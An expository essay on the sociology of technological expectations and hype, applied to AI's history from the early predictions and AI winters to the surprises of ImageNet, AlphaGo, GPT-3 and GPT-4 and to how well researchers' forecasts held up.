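# Hype, underestimation and AI progress since 2012

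## What do "expectation", "promise" and "hype" mean in the study of technology?

New technologies need support before they work. Laboratories spend money for years before they have anything to sell, and students train for jobs that do not exist yet. Both act on beliefs about the future that come largely from what other people say. The sociology of expectations is the study of how statements about a technology's future attract money, people and support, and so shape what engineers build. It is part of science and technology studies, the social science of how researchers and engineers work, and many of its cases come from medicine, nanotechnology and energy.

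Such studies usually present artificial intelligence (AI) as a field that promises too much and then disappoints. Their standard examples are the "AI winters", periods when funders lost patience. The years since 2012 fit that account less well. Deep learning, a method in which artificial neural networks with many layers learn patterns from large amounts of data, displaced many older approaches. It led to the large language model, which is trained on an enormous body of writing to predict the next piece of text and can then answer questions, write software and do other work in words. AI systems have often reached high scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks used to compare them) earlier than researchers, forecasters and critics expected, while some heavily advertised AI products failed. Whether this record counts as hype depends on what the word means, which is less settled than its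 everyday use suggests.

### From promise to requirement

In this literature, an expectation is any statement or shared belief about what a technology will do. A promise is a public statement that a technology will do something, made by someone who wants support for it. The central claim of *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993), a doctoral thesis that did much to start the field, is that promises turn into requirements. Van Lente followed promises at three scales: a research project inside the chemicals company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology (thin barriers that filter liquids and gases), and the worldwide race for high-definition television.

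In a hypothetical case, a group of computer scientists announces that software will one day read any old handwriting. The claim is vague and nobody can check it. A ministry and several national archives accept it anyway, partly because they already believe that some technology will bring progress and only have to decide which one, and partly because they fear that another country will develop the software first. Joly and Le Renard (2021) describe how such promises make a new technology seem necessary and lead many separate actors to plan around the same future.

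Once the ministry accepts the promise, it opens a funding programme, and its officials and the scientists write an agenda that sets out which centuries of handwriting the software must cover and how many errors it may make per page. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, call the result a protected space, meaning that the project has funding and a set of activities for pursuing the promise. But what the scientists offered as a possibility is now a specification with a deadline, and they will have broken a commitment if they miss it. The first results lead to a new, more exact promise, and the loop starts again. The gap between the promise and the work may shrink over several rounds, though Borup and Konrad add that it does not always.

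These obligations also help explain why hopes can collapse suddenly. Advocates who have taken money cannot easily admit to a problem, so they talk the technology up more as doubts grow, until they can no longer do so. *Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003) takes this pattern from van Lente and finds it again in British research on xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into people. The drug company Novartis withdrew its money from the British firm Imutran almost overnight, just as reports of concealed negative findings leaked.

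Researchers using this approach set up the Expectations Network in 2002. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) was the editorial for a double issue of the journal *Technology Analysis and Strategic Management*. The field is still called the sociology of expectations.

### Statements that change the future

Promises become agendas through performativity, the power of a statement about the future to change that future, for example by drawing investment. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) ask their colleagues to study what people do with a forecast in the present rather than whether it is right. One of their examples is Al Gore's name for the internet, the "information superhighway", which made a single line of development seem necessary and gave it momentum. Doubt is performative too. A biologist who tells people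 that stem cells will disappoint makes it a little harder for stem cell researchers to find allies.

Expectations can influence people and institutions, but not how physical materials behave. In the early 1990s, many surgeons and investors believed that pigs with added human genes would soon supply organs that the human body would accept. This belief attracted funding for companies and animal experiments, and it influenced regulation. One British regulator recalled that the official committee had a transplant surgeon and no neurologists because everybody was thinking about whole organs. Researchers had expected the rest to be routine once they overcame hyperacute rejection, the immediate immune attack on a foreign organ, but they then found more immune barriers.

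Performativity can therefore explain who received money and which experiments took place. Whether the technology will work is a separate matter, and proof that a promise served its maker's interests is no proof that the promise is false. (Science studies has a rule to similar effect, the symmetry principle, which asks for the same kinds of explanation for true beliefs as for false ones.)

### How people remember old futures

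Brown and Michael's two best-known ideas also come from the case of xenotransplantation. "Retrospecting prospects" means recalling how the future once looked. "Prospecting retrospects" means using those recollections to judge or promote something new.

They interviewed researchers, surgeons, regulators and patients' representatives about a decade after the excitement. The interviewees largely agreed about what had happened. At least one British company had expected clinical trials in 1996, and people who had shared that optimism now found it naive. They disagreed about stem cells, which were then the new hope of medicine. A kidney surgeon thought the earlier disappointment was no guide to stem cells, because putting a pig's kidney into a human goes against basic biology and stem cells faced no such obstacle. A biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh expected stem cells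 to run into the same problems, because people who need money are under pressure to exaggerate.

The surgeon and the researcher both had the failure of xenotransplantation in mind, but they drew opposite lessons from it. The surgeon reasoned from biology and the researcher from the way science raises money. Remembering xenotransplantation could not settle which of them had the better argument about stem cells, because that required evidence about stem cells. Similarly, a reminder of the AI winters cannot settle whether a new claim about AI is right.

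Brown and Michael suggest that distance from the laboratory explains part of the split. They borrow the idea of a "certainty trough" from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who argued that the people who produce a piece of knowledge know its weak points, those who only use it are more certain of it, and outsiders with other commitments doubt it. Scientists can move between these positions, and may be cautious in the laboratory but certain in front of investors. The pattern is plausible, but the evidence is limited to a handful of interview extracts that Brown and Michael themselves call a small snapshot.

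Two of their warnings apply more generally. People tend to revise their memory of what they once expected to fit what happened, so a dated document is better evidence than a recollection. And the familiar story in which early optimism runs into obstruction easily becomes circular. Observers take high hopes as the sign that a technology is young, and then predict disappointment because it is young.

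### The hype cycle

The best-known version of that story is the hype cycle, a commercial product that the consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995 to help companies decide when to buy a new technology. In *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, Linden and Fenn (2003) describe it as a curve that plots a technology's visibility against its maturity. The curve starts with a trigger, such as a breakthrough or a public demonstration, when there are usually only prototypes. Visibility climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations" while products are still expensive and awkward, then falls into a "trough of disillusionment" as early trials fail in public and suppliers merge or close. Visibility then rises again, more slowly, as products improve. The curve ends on a plateau, which begins when roughly 30 percent of the intended users have adopted the technology or are adopting it. A normal technology takes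 five to eight years to go through these stages, while a fast one takes two to four years and a slow one takes one or two decades.

Gartner's curve is a recognisable description of some technologies, but it has problems as a theory, and some of them are visible in Gartner's own account. Analysts place a technology on the curve by consensus, and in the early phases they rely more on the amount of hype than on the maturity of the technology. They therefore put a technology at the peak because people are talking about it a great deal, and the curve then predicts a fall. This is the circularity that Brown and Michael describe. Linden and Fenn also allow many exceptions. Some technologies, such as text messaging, skip the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies repeat the cycle many times, "ghosts" stay in the trough for years, and others die before the plateau. With so many exceptions, it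 is hard to think of a history that would count against the model. In 2003, AI was one of the phoenixes, and also one of the slow technologies that seem to be always emerging.

In *Technology hypes*, Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon repeat the verdict of the science policy scholar Arie Rip, who called the hype cycle a "folk theory" with weak theoretical grounding and no empirical validation. Gartner still uses it, and its *Understanding the Hype Cycle* places generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, past the peak and in the trough. A technology's place on the curve is a poor guide to what it can do, because visibility can fall while the systems improve. Linden and Fenn themselves expect suppliers to keep improving their products throughout the trough.

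Van Lente, Spitters and Peine point out in *Comparing technological hype cycles* that consultancies use hype cycles to time investments, while scholars of innovation study how expectations influence the people who develop a technology.

### Four meanings of "hype"

People who call a claim hype may mean that it proved false. The Expectations Network comes close to this meaning when it contrasts early hypes with eventual outcomes. This test is simple, but nobody can apply it when the claim is made, and the answer can depend on when one looks. For example, pig organs were a failed promise in 2003, but in March 2024 surgeons in Boston transplanted a kidney from a gene-edited pig into a living patient.

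Calling a claim hype can also mean that it went beyond its evidence, whatever happened afterwards. Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, argues that hype exaggerates the benefits of a piece of science, or the evidence for them, in a way that invites conclusions the evidence does not support. A report can do this even if every sentence in it is true. In 2016 the *Washington Post* reported that a stem cell experiment had helped a stroke patient to walk. The article said that the trial had only eighteen patients and was designed to test safety, but its headline and excited tone encouraged readers to believe the treatment was more powerful than such a trial could show. Intemann distinguishes exaggeration about sound research from fraud, such as the blood-testing company Theranos making up claims about what its technology could do.

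Brown treats hype more as a standard tool of innovators. They compete for the same money and allies, so their promises "almost necessarily" go beyond what a cautious person would say. Hype in this sense is a claim someone makes to attract support, and it may well be sincere or correct.

For Bareis and colleagues, the word "hype" suggests a rise in attention and confidence followed by a fall, which distinguishes it from a "vision" or an "expectation". Researchers can measure the attention by counting newspaper articles, citations or patents, so this kind of hype is the easiest to graph. Bareis and colleagues also note that the word carries a hint of blame, since it raises the question of whether people reacted inappropriately.

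The four meanings can lead to different judgements of the same claim. Two hypothetical cases, again about old handwriting, show how. In the first, a small company tells investors that within two years its software will transcribe parish registers with fewer errors than a trained archivist. Its only evidence is one test on forty pages, all by the same clerk. No newspaper covers the claim, and two years later the software does what the company said. In the second, a university team that is fully funded and not seeking money gives its own program an 80 percent chance of the same result. The team has tested the program on five thousand pages by two hundred clerks, and the error rate has fallen every year for six years. Newspapers cover the program for a few months, then stop when its progress stalls on faded ink.

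| Is it hype if the word means... | The company's claim | The team's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| a claim that proves false? | No | Yes, if one forgets the 20 percent chance of failure |
| a claim that outruns its evidence? | Yes | No |
| a claim made to attract support? | Yes | No |
| a rise and fall in attention? | No | Yes |

Accurate anticipation is a forecast that the evidence of its time supported and that later events bore out within its stated uncertainty. The company's claim came true but went beyond its evidence, so it was lucky, or perhaps shrewd, rather than accurate in this sense. The team's forecast doesn't qualify either, because events went the other way, but the team did nothing wrong in making it. Judging people who promised an AI success therefore requires knowing what evidence they had at the time, not only whether the success happened.

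The most useful working definition of hype is therefore raising expectations beyond what the evidence available at the time supports. An observer can at least try to apply this definition before the outcome is known, and it bears on whether the claim is likely to be true, unlike a question about motives.

Deciding whether a claim is hype still takes judgement, because how much evidence is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Intemann's example is the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine. In 2020 several heads of government promoted it against COVID-19 based on studies with fewer than forty patients each. People with lupus then faced shortages of a drug they needed, and some COVID-19 patients refused to join trials of other treatments. The same enthusiasm might have been forgivable if less had been at stake. The same reasoning applies to warnings. The biologist Patricia Hunt warned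 early, on limited evidence from mice, that a chemical in baby bottles might be dangerous, and somebody who thinks infants deserve extra caution will not blame her for it. Intemann calls an unjustified warning of this kind alarmism and treats it as the pessimistic counterpart of hype. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts about a claim and still disagree about whether it was hype, because they disagree about which error is worse.

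### Whose expectations, and of what

Borup and Konrad propose sorting expectations by who holds them and by their content. Both distinctions are useful in discussing AI. The claim that "AI has disappointed expectations", for example, leaves out who held them.

The people who hold expectations about a technology fall into at least five groups. Promoters want support, researchers build the systems, forecasters put dates and probabilities on events, critics dispute the promises, and the public hears some mixture of all of them. One person can belong to several groups and speak differently in each. Bareis and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that scientists will reject a vision among their own colleagues and still use it to win money from politicians. A laboratory's press release may therefore express different expectations from those its researchers give in an anonymous survey. A system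 that arrives five years later than its promoters said but ten years earlier than most researchers expected has both disappointed and surprised people, and a historian who quotes only one group will miss one of those reactions.

Expectations about a technology can concern its capability, products, deployment or returns, which are worth distinguishing. Capability is what a system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Software for reading old handwriting, for example, may read the test pages with few errors. A product is something a customer can buy and rely on, so the software must also cope with an archive's own bad scans at a price the archive can pay. Deployment is the use of the system in ordinary work, with the institutions and habits this requires. Archivists must check the output, somebody must answer for the mistakes, and the catalogue has to change. Returns are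 what the system earns for its maker or its users, after costs.

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the next. Linden and Fenn call technologies "ghosts" if they basically work but lack the user interest or the business case to spread. One of their examples in 2003 was video on demand, which has since become an ordinary way to watch films. A critic in 2003 could have misread the empty market by concluding that the technology did not work (an error about capability) or that nobody would ever want it (an error about deployment).

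The four do not always come in that order, either. Brown and Michael observe that a promise can immediately raise the value of a company's shares, with no obligation on the entrepreneur to keep it later, so some people make money before a product exists. Other people lose money. In Iceland, many citizens put large amounts of their own money into shares of deCODE, a firm that won commercial rights over a national genetic register. According to Brown, the shares had lost more than 90% of their original value by 2003.

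## Why has AI's history been read as repeated overpromising?

Historians and AI researchers usually describe two booms before the present one. In their account, researchers each time promised machines that could think, and sponsors funded them until the machines failed to arrive. The strongest version of this reading attributes the pattern to how the field raised money, so it applies whatever technique is in fashion. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, rejects much of the usual story but accepts this part. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, he points out that early AI produced almost nothing with clear commercial potential, so its laboratories had to persuade a few rich sponsors that a spectacular success was close.

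When researchers failed to deliver, they then made bigger promises. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec on colleagues who had promised far too much to ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency (later DARPA). They felt unable to promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more. People still compete for money by describing what AI will do, and this history can make today's promises seem likely to fail too.

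### Four promises and two collapses

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. He and Allen Newell published the prediction in 1958, along with others that a computer would prove an important new theorem and compose music. The chess prediction came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Some early researchers had believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human thought, but Deep Blue's methods were of little use for anything else.

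Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Neither prediction came true. In 1983 DARPA promised Congress that its Strategic Computing Initiative would produce military applications, and it chose self-driving vehicles as a test case. It abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987.

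British funders had lost patience much earlier. The applied mathematician James Lighthill spent two months reading about AI and consulting researchers, then gave the Science Research Council what he called a lay person's view. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) published his survey with comments from four specialists. Lighthill saw respectable progress in advanced automation, such as reading printed characters, and in computer models of the nervous system, although both had often disappointed expectations. He thought much less of robot building. Because that work was supposed to join the other two into a single field, his criticism cast doubt on whether AI was a field. The British government then ended support for AI at all but two universities. According to Haigh, the council had commissioned the survey to justify cutting off one controversial laboratory,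 in Edinburgh, which would make the report better evidence of what the funders wanted than of what the technology could do.

The AI boom of the 1980s was based on expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. A leading example was XCON, which turned customers' orders into working configurations of DEC computers. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Buyers then discovered that software meant to replace experts needed new experts to maintain it, as Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM). By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its own systems, a team few other companies could afford, and the market collapsed.

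At a conference panel in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case that some insiders feared, in which, within five years, Strategic Computing failed, every start-up closed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI winter". By the end of the decade, it was happening more or less as he had described.

### What scholars of expectations make of it

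Garvey's essay covers the United States from 1956 to 1996 and draws on published histories, the original papers and recorded interviews. Its main conclusion is that AI's promises were rarely kept but were essential to the field because they brought in funding. Simon and Newell's predictions helped win ARPA's support. When such promises lost credibility around 1970, Simon's former student Edward Feigenbaum turned to warning of threats. In 1981 he praised Japan's new "Fifth Generation" computer project in an invited lecture in Tokyo, then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it. The Japanese plan covered basic research and no commercial products, but the alarm helped start Strategic Computing.

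Garvey covers the years after 2012 in one paragraph, which acknowledges that machine learning has led to breakthroughs in image recognition and games, then turns to rivalry with China. Garvey also writes that AI's booms "have always been followed by busts", a claim that covers two cases.

*Artificial intelligence* (Hirsch-Kreinsen, 2023), a study from TU Dortmund, applies the idea of a "promising technology" to AI in Germany since the 1970s. It draws on policy statements and other documents, earlier research on digitalisation, and 19 interviews with AI experts in business and universities. Hirsch-Kreinsen concludes that a renewed promise drove each stage of German AI, and that vagueness sustains the promise. Because "AI" has no fixed meaning, a ministry, a manufacturer and a computer scientist can all support it while hoping for different things.

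Hirsch-Kreinsen accepts that deep learning gave the boom since 2010 a technical basis and that AI has had considerable success, but focuses more on how displays such as computer victories at Go made the promise believable. The study's forecast is "routinisation", the gradual spread of specialised systems that combine learning with hand-written rules, rather than another AI winter or a machine with general human abilities. The timing of this forecast was unlucky, because the interviews ended in February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and made a general-purpose chatbot the best-known form of AI.

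For the Edinburgh doctoral thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) read documents from the earlier booms and interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain between 2017 and 2019. Many said that hype could damage their research, and many also admitted exaggerating a little to get grants. One, under the pseudonym Aaron Auticous, defended the founders' famous predictions as "motivational statements" that were never meant as forecasts. This is psychologically plausible, but it would excuse almost any failed prediction, and sponsors who funded the research might not accept it.

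Galanos thinks "AI winter" is a poor metaphor because AI is a bundle of techniques, many of which kept improving while the name was out of favour, and because talk of seasons makes another winter sound inevitable. In Galanos's account, hype stays fairly constant but moves between groups and terms. A language researcher who took a master's degree around 2000 could have it named artificial intelligence or informatics, and chose informatics because AI sounded so old-fashioned. The specialists took the results of deep learning seriously. One called them "fantastic" but worried that nobody knew what the networks had learned. Auticous expected enthusiasm to cool, but without "a sharp cold winter".

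Ballatore and Natale (2023), in *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI*, reject the story of rise and fall altogether. Drawing on histories of AI and popular science magazines, they find that enthusiasts and sceptics coexisted even in the optimistic 1960s. They conclude that the dispute between them sustains the idea of a thinking machine, so failures help sustain it too. They class deep learning as "weak AI", good at limited tasks, and argue that each success also raises hope for "strong" AI that would equal a human mind. They expect that hope to be disappointed.

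This is a persuasive account of why people keep talking about thinking machines, but it is little help in judging whether anyone will build one, since on this view successes and failures both strengthen the myth. Ballatore and Natale say they are agnostic about whether strong AI is possible, so they base their expectation of disappointment mainly on AI's past.

### How much can the past cycles show?

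AI has had few boom-and-bust cycles to reason from, and Haigh argues that only the downturn of the late 1980s was a real winter. In 1973, the year of the Lighthill report, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American professional body for computing, had 1,241 members, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, in the middle of the supposed first winter, it had 3,500. Membership is only a rough measure of research, but this growth suggests that the field was not collapsing. Money did become scarcer at a few famous laboratories, and people from those laboratories wrote many of the field's memoirs. One reason for the shortage was that Congress, worried during the Vietnam War about military influence on universities, barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military use.

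Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from very few cases, illustrates how little this settles. The rule divides the number of collapses plus one by the number of booms plus two. Two collapses in two booms give a three in four chance of a collapse after the next boom. Haigh's count of one collapse in two booms gives a one in two chance, the same as the formula gives with no evidence.

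Even these figures depend on the booms being independent and alike. Among the national programmes of the 1980s, the American, British and European ones all responded to Japan's, so their failures should not count as separate cases. The downturns also did not reach every country. Hirsch-Kreinsen found that the criticism of the 1970s hardly affected Germany, and in South Korea AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

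The two booms also promised different things. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many old forecasts to their original sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, concludes that the hype before about 1973 concerned machines with human-level intelligence, while that of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs. The founders were wrong about what AI could do. XCON did its job, but such systems cost ordinary companies too much to keep running. Saying that AI "failed twice" therefore combines an error about capability with a failure of deployment.

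Muehlhauser also found that people exaggerate how much the founders promised. Simon's line about "any work that a man can do" comes from a passage in which he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that require handling rough surroundings flexibly or dealing with others face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

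More typical researchers were less optimistic. In a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, 27 percent expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later than that. The quotations that fill histories of AI come from the field's optimists, so they are poor evidence of what researchers as a group expected.

In the later winter, funding and use of the name "AI" declined more than research did. Haigh reports in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. During the decline, researchers at IBM made rapid progress in speech recognition and machine translation, both of which Lighthill had listed as very disappointing. They replaced hand-written grammar with statistics drawn from huge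 collections of text, and by the end of the 1990s an ordinary personal computer could take dictation. Because the researchers did not call this work AI, a history that follows the label counts the failures of these years but misses some of the successes.

Today's dominant technique also differs from that of both earlier booms, whose programs manipulated symbols by rules people had written, whereas a neural network adjusts itself to fit examples. Haigh is scathing about current AI hype, yet in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, he writes that in the 2010s machine learning "exceeded expectations in one application after another". Defenders of the standard reading can reply that their argument was always about money and incentives, and Galanos's interviews with grant applicants support this. Those incentives are a fair reason to distrust a date someone predicts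 while seeking funding, but not to conclude that the technology will fail.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the most impressive critic of the first AI boom, based his argument on the technology. In 1965 he attacked the methods AI researchers were then using. Muehlhauser expected to find the critique poor but judged it largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote that "digital computers" could not do something when he meant computers programmed in the style of the day, so his critique did not rule out other approaches. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of machine, one in which no single component had a simple function of its own.

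Neural networks are roughly of that kind, and they had already disappointed people once. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that the Perceptron, a network the US military had funded in the late 1950s, could learn to recognise only a limited range of patterns. Elaine Rich gave networks two sentences in her textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (1983), on the grounds that no attempt to build a learning program from a random network had met with any success. Three years later David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train networks with several layers, which removed the limits that Minsky and Papert had found. By 1996 commercial machines were using neural networks to read the handwritten digits on cheques.

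## Which advances since 2012 surprised AI researchers and their critics?

The results that most changed what people expected of neural networks were a win in an image recognition contest in 2012, AlphaGo's defeat of a Go champion in 2016, the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and ChatGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023. Researchers and critics left far more dated forecasts for some of these results than for others.

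### ImageNet, 2012

ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million labelled photographs, and its organisers ran an annual contest using part of it. Each program learned from about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, then made five guesses about what each new picture showed. Its error rate was the share of pictures for which all five guesses were wrong.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the 2012 ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runners-up from the University of Tokyo, according to ImageNet's published results. The Toronto team used extra training images, but its version without them still had an error rate of 16.4 percent. The three teams behind Toronto finished within one percentage point of each other.

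The winning program was a neural network with 60 million adjustable numbers. The team trained it for about a week on two graphics cards, and it learned directly from the raw pixels. All five rival teams used hand-designed measurements of images, such as descriptions of edges and colours, and trained a simpler program to sort pictures by them. These methods were still improving, but slowly. The Amsterdam team reported an error rate about 8 percent below that of its previous year's system, and a team from Xerox and the French institute INRIA reported a gain of about 2 percent.

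Nobody seems to have published a forecast of the winning score. In the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the three winners recall that most vision researchers thought that a vision system had to be carefully designed by hand and that training a neural network on labelled examples would never be enough. This is the winners' own account, written years later, but the rivals' entries support it.

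In the original paper, the team also predicted that it could improve its results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". By early 2015 a neural network had an error rate of 4.94 percent on the same contest's pictures, slightly below the 5.1 percent estimated for a human. Better network designs also contributed to the improvement, but the forecast was a good one and the team had evidence for it.

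### AlphaGo, 2016

*Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) rated the best Go programs as strong amateurs on a full-size board. Chess programs look ahead through possible moves and add up the value of the pieces. This works badly in Go, which can offer more than 250 moves at each turn, compared with about 40 in chess, and nobody had found a simple way to score a position. The best Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many random games from a position and counts how often each side wins. *Go-bot, go* reported that progress had slowed in the previous few years, but predicted that programs would "eventually" match the grandmasters.

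Two months earlier, *Wired* had asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, when a machine would beat a top Go player without a head start. Coulom guessed "maybe ten years" and added that he did not like making predictions. *The Mystery of Go* (2014), a blog post that quotes the article, shows that many Go players doubted a machine would ever do it. In the comments, one reader asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The reader predicted that this approach would not match the best existing programs.

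AlphaGo, built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, combined those two techniques with Monte Carlo search. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, perhaps the strongest player of the previous decade, 4–1 in March 2016. Lee said afterwards, "I didn't expect to lose" (quoted in Robohub, *Google's Go-playing AI system beat Korean grandmaster 4 out of 5 games*, 2016).

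In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), wrote that the win came "a decade earlier than many predicted". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is nearly true of Coulom, whose prediction was off by about eight years. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* also reports that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away.

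In 2007 Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, predicted that a program would beat the best human Go players in about ten years, which was almost exactly right. But he wrongly thought Monte Carlo methods would play no significant role in such a program.

Some of the surprise came from the resources DeepMind put into Go. Small groups with modest computers had written most earlier Go programs, and it was natural to base forecasts on their rate of progress. DeepMind had a team of 20 and Google's hardware. Someone who had known in 2014 that Go would get this much effort might reasonably have forecast an earlier date.

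### The wall of 2019 and GPT-3

At the end of 2019, several prominent researchers thought that deep learning was running short of easy gains. Yoshua Bengio, one of its pioneers, said at the field's main conference that machines "learn in a very narrow way", need far more data than people do, and still make stupid mistakes. Brendan Dixon, a software architect who had predicted another AI winter a year earlier, quoted these remarks with some satisfaction in Mind Matters' *Just a light frost—or AI winter?*. His *So Is an AI Winter Really Coming This Time?*, also in Mind Matters, quotes a BBC report in which Verena Rieser, a professor of conversational AI in Edinburgh, described "a general feeling of plateau".

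Jerome Pesenti, the head of AI at Facebook, made the most specific prediction, which was about the cost of experiments. In July 2019 he said that companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most computing power they could afford for one experiment, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Has a Compute Dependency Problem, Facebook VP Says*. In a *Wired* interview that December, excerpted by the blogger JL (2019), he said that the cost of the top experiments was rising tenfold each year and might already be in seven figures. He said it would not reach nine or ten figures, because "nobody can afford that", so the field was going to hit the wall and in many ways already had.

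Mic's *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down* reported this to mean that AI was reaching its maximum capacity. But Pesenti had also said that some areas had not yet reached the limit of scaling, and Fudzilla's *AI about to hit a wall* (2019) quotes him as saying that the field was "still progressing fast".

Pesenti was right that costs could not keep growing tenfold a year. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* had found that the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing at roughly that rate. At that pace, an experiment that cost $1 million in 2019 would have cost $10 billion by 2023, and nobody spent anything like that on a single training run. But companies were willing to pay far more than Pesenti thought possible, partly because the models trained in the meantime had worked so well. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had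 cost more than $100 million, or nine figures, to train.

One of those models was GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, less than six months after the interview. It had 175 billion adjustable numbers, nearly 3,000 times as many as the Toronto network of 2012. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, but it could translate, answer questions or do simple arithmetic when a user gave it an instruction or a few examples. This was a good answer to Bengio's complaint about narrowness, but not to the complaints about data and stupid mistakes.

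GPT-3 also scored 44 percent on MMLU, a benchmark released in September 2020 that consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Most other models scored about 25 percent, which is what guessing would produce.

The evidence that GPT-3 surprised researchers is mostly indirect, because few people had forecast anything so specific. The closest thing to such a forecast is a survey from late 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues, 2022). Respondents gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2060. Among those who had also answered a similar survey in 2016, the date moved from 2062 to 2076. This group was too small for the change to be statistically significant, but the survey shows no sign that researchers expected progress to speed up.

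### What Marcus predicted in 2022

The best-known warning that progress might halt was *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022. Marcus was more cautious than the title, writing that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits" and was perhaps approaching a point of diminishing returns.

Marcus gave two main reasons. Researchers at OpenAI had found that language models predict text steadily better as they grow and train on more data. Marcus objected that this trend might not last, and that predicting words is different from understanding them. He also cited studies of models larger than GPT-3, in which greater size brought more fluency but faltering gains in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. In one test, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had GPT-3 continue a story in which somebody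 adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and it wrote that the person drank the mixture and died.

As a remedy, Marcus proposed hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, like those used in algebra or ordinary software. He was encouraged by a 2021 contest in NetHack, a computer game that creates a new dungeon each time it is played. A symbol-based program beat the best deep learning entry by a score of 3 to 1.

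Of the essay's warnings, the one about reasoning proved the least accurate. In January 2021, the best model solved about 7 percent of the problems in MATH, a benchmark taken from high-school mathematics contests. By June 2022, three months after the essay, the best model solved 50 percent. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 86.4 percent on MMLU, about twice GPT-3's result and close to the 89.8 percent estimated for experts in each subject.

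Marcus was much closer to right about truthfulness. OpenAI warned in its report on GPT-4 that the model still "hallucinates" facts, meaning it makes them up. Models in 2026 still give confident false answers, although they answer far more factual questions correctly than GPT-3 did.

The case for hybrids is harder to judge. Many chatbots now run programs to calculate or use search engines to look up facts, which makes them hybrids in a sense. But a neural network still controls when to use these tools, and engineers didn't have to write its general knowledge as rules. Progress also didn't come from size alone. To make ChatGPT, OpenAI trained a language model further on people's ratings of its answers.

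Marcus has stood by the essay. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he wrote that he would "absolutely raise the same concerns". He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. That fairly describes part of it, but a reader in March 2022 would also have expected slow progress in reasoning, and reasoning instead improved quickly over the next twelve months.

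### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the surveys

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was a refined version of models that OpenAI already sold to software developers, so some of the surprise was at how many people wanted to use it. The surprise at GPT-4 was more about what it could do.

For these advances, there are systematic forecasts made beforehand. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in May and June 2016. They asked when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, and combined the answers to estimate the year by which each task had an even chance of being feasible.

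| Task | Even chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing shop employee | 2022 | No robot could do it by then |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league in 2019, but did not show that it could do this |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | Language models could do it by early 2023 at the latest |
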